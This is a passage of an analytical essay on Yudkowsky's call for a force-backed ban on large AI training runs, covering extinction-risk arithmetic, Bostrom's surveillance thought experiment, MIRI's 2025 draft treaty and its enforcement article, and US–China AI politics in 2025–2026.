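The last row is closest to Yudkowsky's view. If an AI project will almost certainly kill everyone and the measure removes half the risk, the measure passes easily even when only people alive today are counted. The formula overstates the harm of the war here, because some of its victims would have died from AI anyway. Someone who is nearly certain of doom therefore doesn't need to appeal to lexical priority or trillions of future people. The 2023 essay is mostly about people alive now, including children, and its case depends mainly on *p* and *s*. Torres's and Singer's criticisms apply better to an argument that starts from a small probability or an enormous future population.

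Arguments about Yudkowsky's plan usually focus on *p*, the probability that AI causes extinction. The LessWrong commenter who thought the plan sensible above 99 percent and insane below 20 percent did not mention how much of the risk it would remove. Counting only people alive today, a measure that removes half the risk passes once *p* is above about 6 percent, while one that removes a tenth passes only above about 31 percent. Even at 99 percent, a measure fails if it removes less than about 3 percent of the risk. A strike could easily achieve that little if the attacked country rebuilt its data center underground, or if another developer trained the same system a year later. Yudkowsky gave much more attention to why AI would kill everyone than to how much a strike would reduce the risk.

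His estimate of *p* should also account for the chance that his reasoning is mistaken. Bostrom observed in 2013 that when scientists calculate a very small risk, the chance of a flaw in their analysis may be greater than the risk itself. He was warning against false reassurance, but an analysis that finds a high risk can be flawed too. Suppose someone's argument gives a *p* of 0.99, but she thinks there is a 90% chance that it contains a serious mistake, and without the argument she would put *p* at 0.01. Her overall estimate should then be about 0.11, too low to justify a measure that removes only a tenth of the risk. If she thinks the chance of a mistake is 50%, her estimate is 0.5, which is high enough to justify the measure. Doubt about one's own reasoning can therefore reverse the conclusion, but only if the doubt is large.

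### Do finite weights solve the problem?

One reply to the critics is to give extinction a large but finite weight instead of lexical priority. The calculation would still favor destroying Germany in Häggström's case if *V* is more than about 80 trillion lives, and Bostrom's lowest estimate is far higher than that.

The reply works better for people who have a reason to use a small *V*. Some think that failing to create a future person harms nobody, so they count mainly the people who would die. Others might doubt that humanity has such a long future. Suppose every century carried a one-in-six risk of extinction, as Ord estimates for this one. Humanity would last about six more centuries on average, and with a constant population and lives of about a century, *V* would be about 50 billion. For *V* to approach 10^16, the risk would have to fall sharply and stay low for a very long time. Ord's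 estimate is for this century alone, so this calculation is only a reason to be careful about combining pessimism about the dangers with confidence in a long future.

### War as another path to extinction

Anyone who considers extinction the worst outcome also has to count the chance that trying to prevent it will cause it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that an all-out nuclear war might cause extinction, because nobody knew its climatic effects well and because civilisation could collapse, leaving any survivors in stone-age conditions that they might not survive for long. He did not think a smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, would be an existential risk. On this view, attacking a data center in Russia would carry a much greater existential risk than attacking one in a country with a few dozen warheads.

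In the worked example, even the lexical rule would forbid the measure if *r* were above 2 percent instead of the assumed 1 percent. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The case for the measure is weaker still if ruin includes permanent tyranny, which worldwide surveillance might make possible.

Counting the danger of the preventive action itself also answers Häggström's case better than finite weights do. A nuclear attack large enough to destroy Germany could draw other nuclear powers into the war. If the attack had even a two-in-a-million chance of ending humanity, it would be more likely to do so than the weapon it was meant to stop, and a leader who put preventing extinction first would not launch it.

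Repetition makes this problem worse. Taleb and colleagues warn that people often accept a small risk of ruin as a one-time exception, then accept it again, until ruin is almost certain. They are writing about risky technologies, and a worldwide AI ban could prevent many dangerous training runs. But enforcing the ban might also require many confrontations. If each carried a 5 percent risk of nuclear war, fourteen would make a war more likely than not.

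This reply helps only when the remedy itself threatens humanity. Suppose the leader could kill everyone in Germany without endangering anyone else. The killing would then carry no risk of extinction to weigh against the risk from the doomsday weapon, so someone who still thinks it is wrong needs a different reason.

### Do moral limits survive when everyone might die?

Some acts may be wrong no matter how much good they do. On this view, it would be wrong for a leader to deliberately kill millions of innocent people, even to reduce the risk of extinction. Bombing a data center is a harder case because the attackers would be aiming at machines, far fewer people would die, and the usual conditions for a just war might permit it.

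Bostrom thought that respect for sovereignty has to give way when the alternative is the destruction of humankind. One argument for extending this to other moral limits is that observing them may protect nobody. If an AI project is almost certain to kill everyone, the people whom the allies refuse to bomb will die anyway. But in Häggström's case, only about 80 of the 80 million people in Germany can be expected to die from the weapon, and the attack would also kill all the others, who could otherwise be expected to live. The probability of extinction can therefore matter even to someone who refuses to add up lives.

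But this argument goes too far if it means that people who are going to die lose their protection against being killed. A surgeon may not kill a dying patient for his organs, even to save several other people. Perhaps the comparison fails because the patient gains nothing from the operation, whereas people in the country the allies attack might survive along with everyone else. That would depend on whether the attack was likely to work, and the people killed in it would not benefit.

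Many people will want a compromise in which moral limits apply in ordinary emergencies but not when the stakes are high enough. They then have to say how likely extinction must be before the limits stop applying, and they face the same problem as the government that ignored every risk below one in a million. The compromise also gives anyone who wants to use force a reason to exaggerate the danger. An absolute limit removes that reason, but it could forbid the only act that would save everyone, including the people the limit is meant to protect.

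## Would preventing extinction require watching everyone?

Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every GPU sold, and an obvious worry is that the tracking would not end there. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom had already considered what governments might need to do if an invention put mass destruction within anyone's reach, and he described a system that watches everyone on Earth all the time.

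### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compared inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a drawn ball back. He thought humanity had avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

He illustrated this with nuclear weapons. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose that a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it. Governments could not have confiscated materials that are in every home. Very few people want to destroy a city, but among billions there would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities.

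Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." In that condition, the police can't reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly hurt them too. By devastation he meant anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of extinction, so the case for drastic measures doesn't depend on giving extinction infinite weight.

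Besides the easily made bomb, Bostrom imagined other kinds of black ball: a weapon that strongly rewards the state that strikes first, a much worse version of global warming in which millions of people each do a little damage, and an experiment that destroys the planet although everyone involved thought it was safe. Watching individuals helps most against the easily made bomb. It does little about the first-strike weapon, because the danger comes from governments, and he thought stronger control at home might make conflicts between states worse.

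Bostrom suggested that a race to build superintelligence could resemble the first-strike case. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to someone more reckless. If so, the remedy is an agreement among a few powerful developers, which does not require cameras in people's homes. If one person could build a dangerous system on an ordinary computer, the problem would be more like the easy bomb.

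### The high-tech panopticon

To guard against the easy bomb, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon," named after a prison design in which a guard can observe every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and the officers are themselves monitored by software and human overseers.

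He calculated that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output. The $140 is a price the technology might reach, not an estimate of the cost in 2019. He thought savings on police, courts and prisons might more than pay for it.

Bostrom argued that governments might have to build a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly unused. If a blogger published a recipe for mass destruction, they might have only hours or days to respond, but a reliable system would take years to build. He admitted that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism," since a later ruler would only need to switch it on. To reduce the danger, he suggested requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone could use the system, and showing each user only the information the task requires.

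Readers disagree about whether Bostrom recommended any of this. He wrote that he offered "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments. He left open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thought it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claimed only to have found a reason, which others might outweigh, for more surveillance and stronger global governance. In a discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that the essay treated the idea as Bostrom's plan, and the author conceded that some of the wording had been sloppy.

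Bostrom's argument is still alarming, even though it is conditional. He argued that if one person could start a pandemic that kills billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens closely would be a "delinquent member of the international community," even if it refused because its constitution protects privacy. He compared such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He also noted that, as far as this hypothesis is concerned, a single superpower would be enough if it were strong enough to impose the necessary measures on everyone else.

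### Tyranny as a permanent catastrophe

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this kind of protection could be more dangerous than the disasters it is meant to prevent. His chapter *The totalitarian threat* (2008), in a book Bostrom co-edited, examined the possibility of a totalitarian world government that does not fall. In a passage he posted on Econlib (2008), he estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He argued that people who turn to world government for protection against global catastrophes could easily be preparing the way for a totalitarian one.

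When he announced the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan wrote that one consolation in the history of totalitarianism is that its major regimes were short-lived. Soviet leaders killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin died, and the Communists lost power in 1991. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people live more normally after Mao's death. A world government might last much longer. It would have no foreign enemy to defeat it and no freer country for its subjects to flee to, and people wearing freedom tags would find it hard to organise a revolt. Bostrom similarly warned that such a government might never allow anyone to try an alternative.

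Caplan acknowledged that his 5 percent involved guesswork. It also covers every route to world tyranny, so it doesn't show how much any particular surveillance system would add to the risk. But his argument matters to anyone who puts avoiding ruin first, because permanent tyranny would also be ruin under Bostrom's definition of existential risk. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction and surveillance would remove half of that risk. If permanent tyranny counts as equally bad, surveillance makes ruin more likely if it adds more than half a percentage point to the chance of tyranny. If the chance of extinction is 50 percent, surveillance would have to add more than 25 points. Someone might also reject the equal weighting, since people could still recover from even a very long tyranny.

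Bostrom replied that a careful system that governments build in calm times might reduce the danger of tyranny if it kept them from building a worse one in a panic. This is possible, but it assumes that governments would stop at the careful system when the panic came.

### What AI monitoring would involve

The most detailed plan for monitoring AI is much narrower than the panopticon. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows whom the main rules would affect.

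| Rule | Whom it touches | Whom it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents must be on a register and in monitored sites | Cloud companies, AI developers, supercomputer centres, some military and intelligence agencies | Owners of gaming computers and small servers |
| Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval | Companies and universities that train medium-sized models | Hobbyists who train small models, and people who only use existing ones |
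| Training runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal | The leading AI developers | Projects with a special exemption, such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Inspectors track new AI chips from the factory onwards | Chipmakers, their suppliers, and countries outside the treaty | People in member countries who buy phones and other ordinary electronics |
| Governments restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or defeat the monitoring | AI researchers, chip designers, and those who fund, teach or publish them | Researchers working on specific applications, such as drug discovery |

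Governments would have 120 days to find the large clusters and move them to declared sites. Every 90 days, they would have to update the register of each cluster's location and the type, number and, where available, serial numbers of its chips. The limit of sixteen would apply to chips that share a building or a fast network, or that work together on one task. Loose chips would stay off the register, although governments would make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales in case someone assembled a cluster from them. A small firm with three standard eight-chip servers in one building would be over the limit and might have to move them to a larger data center and use them remotely.

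A developer whose training run needed approval would hand over the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and they would allow only techniques on an approved list. Training data can include health records and other personal information, so the inspections would also affect some people who have never trained a model. Scher and colleagues propose limiting and logging the inspectors' access.

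The chip limit helps enforce the training thresholds. According to Scher and colleagues, sixteen H100s under favourable conditions would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. Someone with a small unregistered cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would take far longer to complete a run that is banned outright.

Research is harder to monitor than hardware. Scher and colleagues would rely on intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers, and programmes for whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Those people would bear far more of the burden than the general public. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) points out that tracking and interviewing these researchers would fail if they moved to countries that refuse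 to cooperate. That would give governments a reason to restrict where AI researchers may live, though neither plan proposes this.

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks researchers. They argue that the present course carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The comparison is fair if superintelligence can be controlled, but they propose the treaty mainly because they think nobody knows how to make it safe. Their argument is therefore most useful for persuading people who fear the AI's owners more than the AI itself.

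### Why the monitoring might spread

Critics can argue that these limits, like the cap Yudkowsky proposed, would have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. They also report an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, saved about two years' worth of computation on its own. Another such invention could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

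The estimates Barnett cites range from a factor of three to a factor of sixty each year. If the factor is *g*, the cluster that matches sixteen of today's chips after *t* years has

16 / *gᵗ*

chips. This number reaches one after about two and a half years if *g* is 3, and after about eight months if *g* is 60.

A single chip would not necessarily be dangerous by then, because Scher and colleagues set their limits well below the level they think dangerous. How long this margin lasts depends on how much computation it takes to train the smallest dangerous system, which nobody knows. Suppose it would take 10^27 FLOP today. At the slower rate, it would take 10^24 FLOP after about six years, and sixteen unregistered chips could then train the system in two more years. At the faster rate, that training could begin in less than two years. Governments could lower the limit to eight chips, or to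 one, but each reduction would put more people under surveillance and make violations harder to find.

Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body could lower the limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues do not want the limits lowered so far that they cover home computers. They doubt that anyone could monitor these machines and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable."

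This is their main reason for restricting research. If algorithms stop improving, governments can keep the limits where they are and leave ordinary computer owners alone. They would, in effect, watch tens of thousands of researchers instead of billions of devices. Barnett thinks that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some research restrictions. Even an imperfect ban would probably slow progress, because large companies would no longer openly fund the work. But a few secret discoveries, which couldn't be undone, could make the limits too high.

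Dangerous models that already exist are an even greater problem. Barnett writes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, can take up about one terabyte, so a copy could fit on a portable drive. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might not be able to prove it to its rivals. Inspectors would then have to monitor small clusters and examine what people do with existing models, which the 2025 draft tries to avoid.

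Limits on human researchers also become less effective if a model can do AI research itself. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not seem capable enough for this to be a serious problem. Their plan depends on that judgment, which becomes less secure as models become more capable.

Barnett does not say when monitoring will become impossible, and he doubts that anyone would recognise the moment. He thinks progress in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model are almost impossible to reverse, but that governments could more easily recover from other setbacks, such as a loss of confidence in their monitoring equipment. He works at MIRI and helped write the 2025 draft, so his paper isn't independent support for it. But people who want a treaty gain little by exaggerating how intrusive a late one would be, except as an argument for acting soon.

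### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Defenders of AI monitoring can point out that nuclear controls have not required anyone to watch ordinary citizens. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, according to Scher and colleagues. It uses about 1,400 cameras and over 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has tampered with equipment or nuclear material. More than eighty years after the first bomb, only nine states have nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, but the treaty generally gets credit for keeping the number down.

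Bostrom's thought experiment suggests why so little surveillance was enough. Inspectors could concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody could make a bomb without them. Advanced AI chips are a similar bottleneck for now. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors they use, and only ASML supplies a machine needed to make those processors.

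The comparison weakens once the chips leave the factory. Few businesses have an innocent use for enriched uranium, but companies, hospitals and universities use AI chips for ordinary work. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to locate. To enforce their limit of 16 chips, police might have to examine sales and financial records and question the technicians who install the equipment, even though most buyers would have done nothing wrong.

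Software is also easy to copy, unlike uranium. A thief can give a stolen model to everyone, whereas a bomb's worth of stolen plutonium is enough for only one bomb. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether material is missing, but that kind of check wouldn't reveal that a model had been copied, because the original stays on the owner's computer.

Governments have also restricted nuclear research, which is a less reassuring precedent than their restrictions on nuclear material. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Scher and colleagues cite the law as a model but acknowledge that its constitutionality has never been settled. In the late 1970s, the Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine The Progressive from publishing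 an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the magazine later published it. Bostrom quotes the article's writer, Howard Morland, who argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. The AI draft would forbid teaching or publishing prohibited research, but a critic of the ban might need to discuss that research to show that the ban is a mistake.

An AI treaty would also have to meet a stricter standard than nuclear controls. Nuclear controls only have to slow proliferation, so they can tolerate gaps. Several countries acquired nuclear weapons despite them, and humanity survived. Scher and colleagues write that an AI treaty can't allow even one country to build a superintelligence. Having to prevent every violation would give inspectors a reason to close each gap they find.

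Negotiations over nuclear testing show how hard it is to agree on even a small amount of inspection. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments outside a country could detect explosions in the air, but they couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory, and they reduced their demand to seven visits a year. The Soviets, who regarded inspection as a cover for spying, offered no more than three. In 1963 the two governments and Britain gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that still allowed underground tests.

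Governments once argued over a handful of inspection visits, but later agreements were more intrusive. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors monitor the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years. The AI draft would go much further, with continuous monitoring inside every registered data center, including those that armed forces use, although inspectors could have less physical access to the most sensitive sites. Governments would also have to let a rival's inspectors approve their companies' training runs.

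Governments could compromise, as they did in the 1963 nuclear test ban, and prohibit only what they can detect from outside, such as giant data centers. That would require very little surveillance of citizens, but it wouldn't cover small clusters or secret research. The United States and the Soviet Union could tolerate each other's underground tests because those tests didn't threaten to kill everyone. If Yudkowsky is right about AI, a single hidden training run might kill everyone, so people who share his view have a strong reason to reject the compromise and ask for more surveillance.

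## How would a treaty backed by force work?

Yudkowsky's 2023 essay did not explain who would run the ban on large training runs, who would decide whether a country had broken it, or what would happen before and after an airstrike. MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 answers these questions in detail. Scher and colleagues wrote it as an example for governments to negotiate over and did not expect anyone to adopt it soon.

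### The United States, China and everyone else

The United States and China would lead the coalition because most leading AI developers are there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but let others continue, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

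The two governments would form an Executive Council, which they could later enlarge. The Council could make new decisions only if every member agreed, and any member could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but only the Council could change the treaty. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the rules can change as fast as the technology. A country such as India or France would therefore be opening its data centers to inspectors under rules it could not vote on.

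Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as a province. Scher and colleagues suggest modeling this arrangement on Taiwan's position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a member, but it considers itself bound by the NPT's principles and admits inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

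The main benefit of joining would be access to chips. Members could easily buy AI chips from one another and run them under supervision, while the coalition would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders. The Council would have to approve each transfer of the machines that make chips, even to a member, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. If the embargo were not enough, the coalition could stop outsiders from renting chips over the internet, and it could impose economic sanctions.

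This resembles the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members get civilian nuclear technology in return for accepting inspections. An embargo would put strong pressure on a country with no chips of its own. It would take longer to affect a country that had already stockpiled them, since AI chips typically stay in use for a few years.

A member could leave with twelve months' notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build a superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge finding little precedent for such strict exit terms.

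### What Article XII allows

The draft's enforcement article, Article XII, allows "Protective Actions," including cyberattacks that sabotage AI development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A member could act if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence in violation of the treaty's rules, or was about to try. The target could be another member, a country that never joined, or a private group. Scher and colleagues therefore kept the most disputed part of Yudkowsky's essay, the willingness to bomb a country outside the agreement.

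The article applies to anyone who "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence, but the draft defines this broadly enough to allow what is usually called preventive force, as well as preemptive force. Members would assume that anyone who exceeded the training limits without permission was trying to build a superintelligence. Because the limits include a wide safety margin, a member might use force against a training run that could not produce a dangerous system. The action would still have to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a university over a minor breach.

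Force should also be a last resort. Except in an emergency, members would first have to try other measures, such as trade restrictions, limits on the target's assets, visa bans, or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. But if nobody can tell in advance which training run will be fatal, as Yudkowsky believes, a frightened government could easily call any illegal run an emergency and skip these steps.

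Many arms control agreements leave the threat of force unstated. Scher and colleagues write that an AI treaty could do the same, but they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen. Yudkowsky was explicit for the same reason. They add that a written rule can limit the use of force. Under Article XII, an attacker may not use the attack to take territory, change a government or seize resources. It must publish its purpose, what it is attacking and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once those conditions are met, for example when the coalition confirms that the work has ended or when the target surrenders its chips.

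The Executive Council would review every action. If it found that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it could call for sanctions against the attacker or make it give up AI hardware. But no member would need the Council's permission before striking, so the verdict might come after the data center was destroyed. And because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a verdict against itself. The review would therefore do more to restrain a small country than to restrain the two countries most able to carry out a strike.

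### One case from suspicion to last resort

Suppose a mid-sized member country has hidden 5,000 H100 chips in a warehouse, and an engineer who works there tells the coalition. Members must protect the engineer from retaliation and offer asylum. Another member then files a formal complaint. The suspected country has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation is unconvincing, the United States and China can jointly order a "challenge inspection" of the warehouse. The country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and until then officials from other members may search vehicles leaving the site.

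If the country refuses, the Council can demand the chips, call for sanctions, or recommend force. Members restrict trade and go to the Security Council. If the chips keep running, a member might try to disable them with a cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the warehouse. All signatories, including the country under attack, have promised not to retaliate against a justified action.

The time available for all this depends on the size of the cluster. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, 5,000 H100s would pass the legal limit of 10^24 operations in a little over two days, so the country could break the ban before its explanation was due. But if a dangerous system required 10^27 operations, the same chips would need more than six years, which leaves plenty of time for sanctions. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would need about four months, and few governments give in to sanctions that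 quickly.

A country that never joined would be harder to deal with. It would have no duty to answer questions or admit inspectors, and it would have made no promise not to retaliate. So the draft's main protection against escalation would be missing in the case that most worried Yudkowsky's critics.

The procedure also fails if the suspect is one of the two leading countries. China could veto an inspection of a Chinese site, leaving the United States to rely on its own intelligence and on a threat to bomb a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to distrust each other, so their draft would let each country run its own verification and see everything the technical body learns. They also mention an option they left out of the draft, a kill switch that would let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. That would be far less dangerous than an airstrike,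 but each government would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a dispute about something else, such as Taiwan.

### What the draft adds to existing treaties

Scher and colleagues borrowed many of their provisions from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The table compares how the three agreements deal with violations.

| | NPT | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI treaty |
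|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a suspected site | The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for a special inspection | Any member can demand one, unless three quarters of the convention's council vote against it | The United States and China must both agree |
| After a serious breach | The agency reports it to the Security Council | Members can refer it to the Security Council | The Executive Council can call for sanctions or recommend force, and any member can act on its own |
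| Leaving | Three months' notice | 90 days' notice | Twelve months' notice and the loss of all large clusters |
| Countries outside | Members may not help them get nuclear weapons | Members may not give them chemical weapons | Members may use force against them |

The draft is weaker than the Chemical Weapons Convention on inspections, because a single Council member can prevent one. It is much stronger on force. Under the older treaties, members who want military action normally have to persuade the Security Council, where Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States each have a veto. The draft would give every member standing permission to take military action, and the others would have agreed not to punish it for doing so. Scher and colleagues base this permission on the right of self-defence.

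Scher and colleagues cite Iran and Iraq as precedents. The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times over its nuclear programme, and lifted most of them after Iran accepted limits in 2015. After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission oversaw the destruction of Iraq's chemical, biological and other banned weapons, and Iraq's failure to cooperate led to a bombing campaign in 1998. Scher and colleagues also list the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iran in June 2025. These examples show that governments will sometimes attack another country's weapons programme, but not that they would sign a treaty allowing attacks on their own.

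North Korea's nuclear program is an argument for backing an AI treaty with force. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and kept its arsenal despite Security Council sanctions. If one such failure with AI could kill everyone, a treaty that stops at sanctions isn't enough. But nobody bombed North Korea to enforce the NPT, so a government tempted to break an AI treaty might doubt that the coalition enforcing it would carry out a threat to attack.

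### Would states comply without heavy enforcement?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a ban on superintelligence would hardly need enforcement, and quotes Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes as an example of the opposite assumption. The paper mainly argues against the idea that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. Supporters of a race assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this.

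Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and conclude that a race to build superintelligence would be terrible for the countries in it. A rival might attack before the project was finished. The developers might lose control of a system powerful enough to defeat any army. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge could overthrow their own country's democracy. A well-informed government would therefore prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected others to.

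Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each of two governments scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. A government that holds back can expect a score of 10*p*, while one that races can expect 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if

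10*p* > 1 + *p*,

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 percent. With these numbers, inspectors don't need to catch every violation. They only have to convince each government that the other is reasonably likely to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does.

Katzke and Futerman also think inspectors could check compliance without learning many military secrets, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that satellites can see. They concede this would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or use far less computation.

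But their argument still relies on the threat of force. They write that once leaders understand the danger, the prospect of war with a rival "may be enforcement enough." They disagree with Scher and colleagues partly about whether to put that threat in writing.

The argument also fails for a government that does not believe in the danger. If it thinks superintelligence will be easy to control and expects immense wealth and power from it, it might give a score of 12, instead of 2, to being the only country that builds one. Racing is then worth 12*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 11*p*, which is more than 10*p* whatever *p* is, so this government would race however much it trusted others to hold back.

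A penalty could make the government hold back. If it were certain to lose more than 2 points through sanctions or the destruction of its hardware, holding back would again be the better choice. If the coalition punished only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 points. The numbers are invented, but enforcement clearly matters most for poorly informed governments, which Katzke and Futerman leave out by assuming that everyone is well informed.

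Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once they understand the danger, but want airstrikes available to deter any government that wrongly thinks a recklessly built superintelligence would be beneficial. A government that thinks the danger is imaginary may be hard to deter, though, because it may also doubt that others would start a war over it.

### The politics of a ban since 2025

The draft treaty appeared two months after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares make the same case about extinction as the 2023 essay. Late in 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely. The signatories, who included Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama, and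 Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, did not have to accept anything like Article XII.

In a mid-2026 article in the magazine Persuasion, Andrea Miotti, head of the nonprofit ControlAI, called for an international ban. He wrote that more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers were warning of the danger and calling for binding limits. To deter outsiders from building a superintelligence, he suggested export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence agencies, and did not mention military force. His proposal will probably attract more support than MIRI's draft, but he did not explain what the members would do about a country that endured the sanctions, as North Korea has.

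The United States and China have begun to talk about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. In a November speech, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, and that they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). These are steps toward the hotlines and shared testing standards that Scher and colleagues recommend among the preparations for a treaty, but Bessent did not mention limits on training or chips.

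Trump has refused to slow AI down. In September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 19 November 2026, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it. *US opposes 'globalist regulation' of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (News, 2026) also quotes him calling AI "almost completely good," with some bad elements that people had to manage carefully. His position is a serious problem for MIRI's plan, because the coalition could put pressure on a small country that doubted the danger but would not exist if the US president doubted it.

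China's president, Xi Jinping, sounded more cautious, but he did not propose a halt either. When he met Trump in Shenzhen that day, he called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That agreement would restrict how armies use AI without limiting how powerful it becomes.

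AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. MIRI's draft depends on the United States and China running chip controls together, but in late 2026 the United States was still using them against China. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December and were expected to return to the tariff cuts they had left unfinished in Shenzhen.

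## Would states attack each other's AI projects without a treaty?

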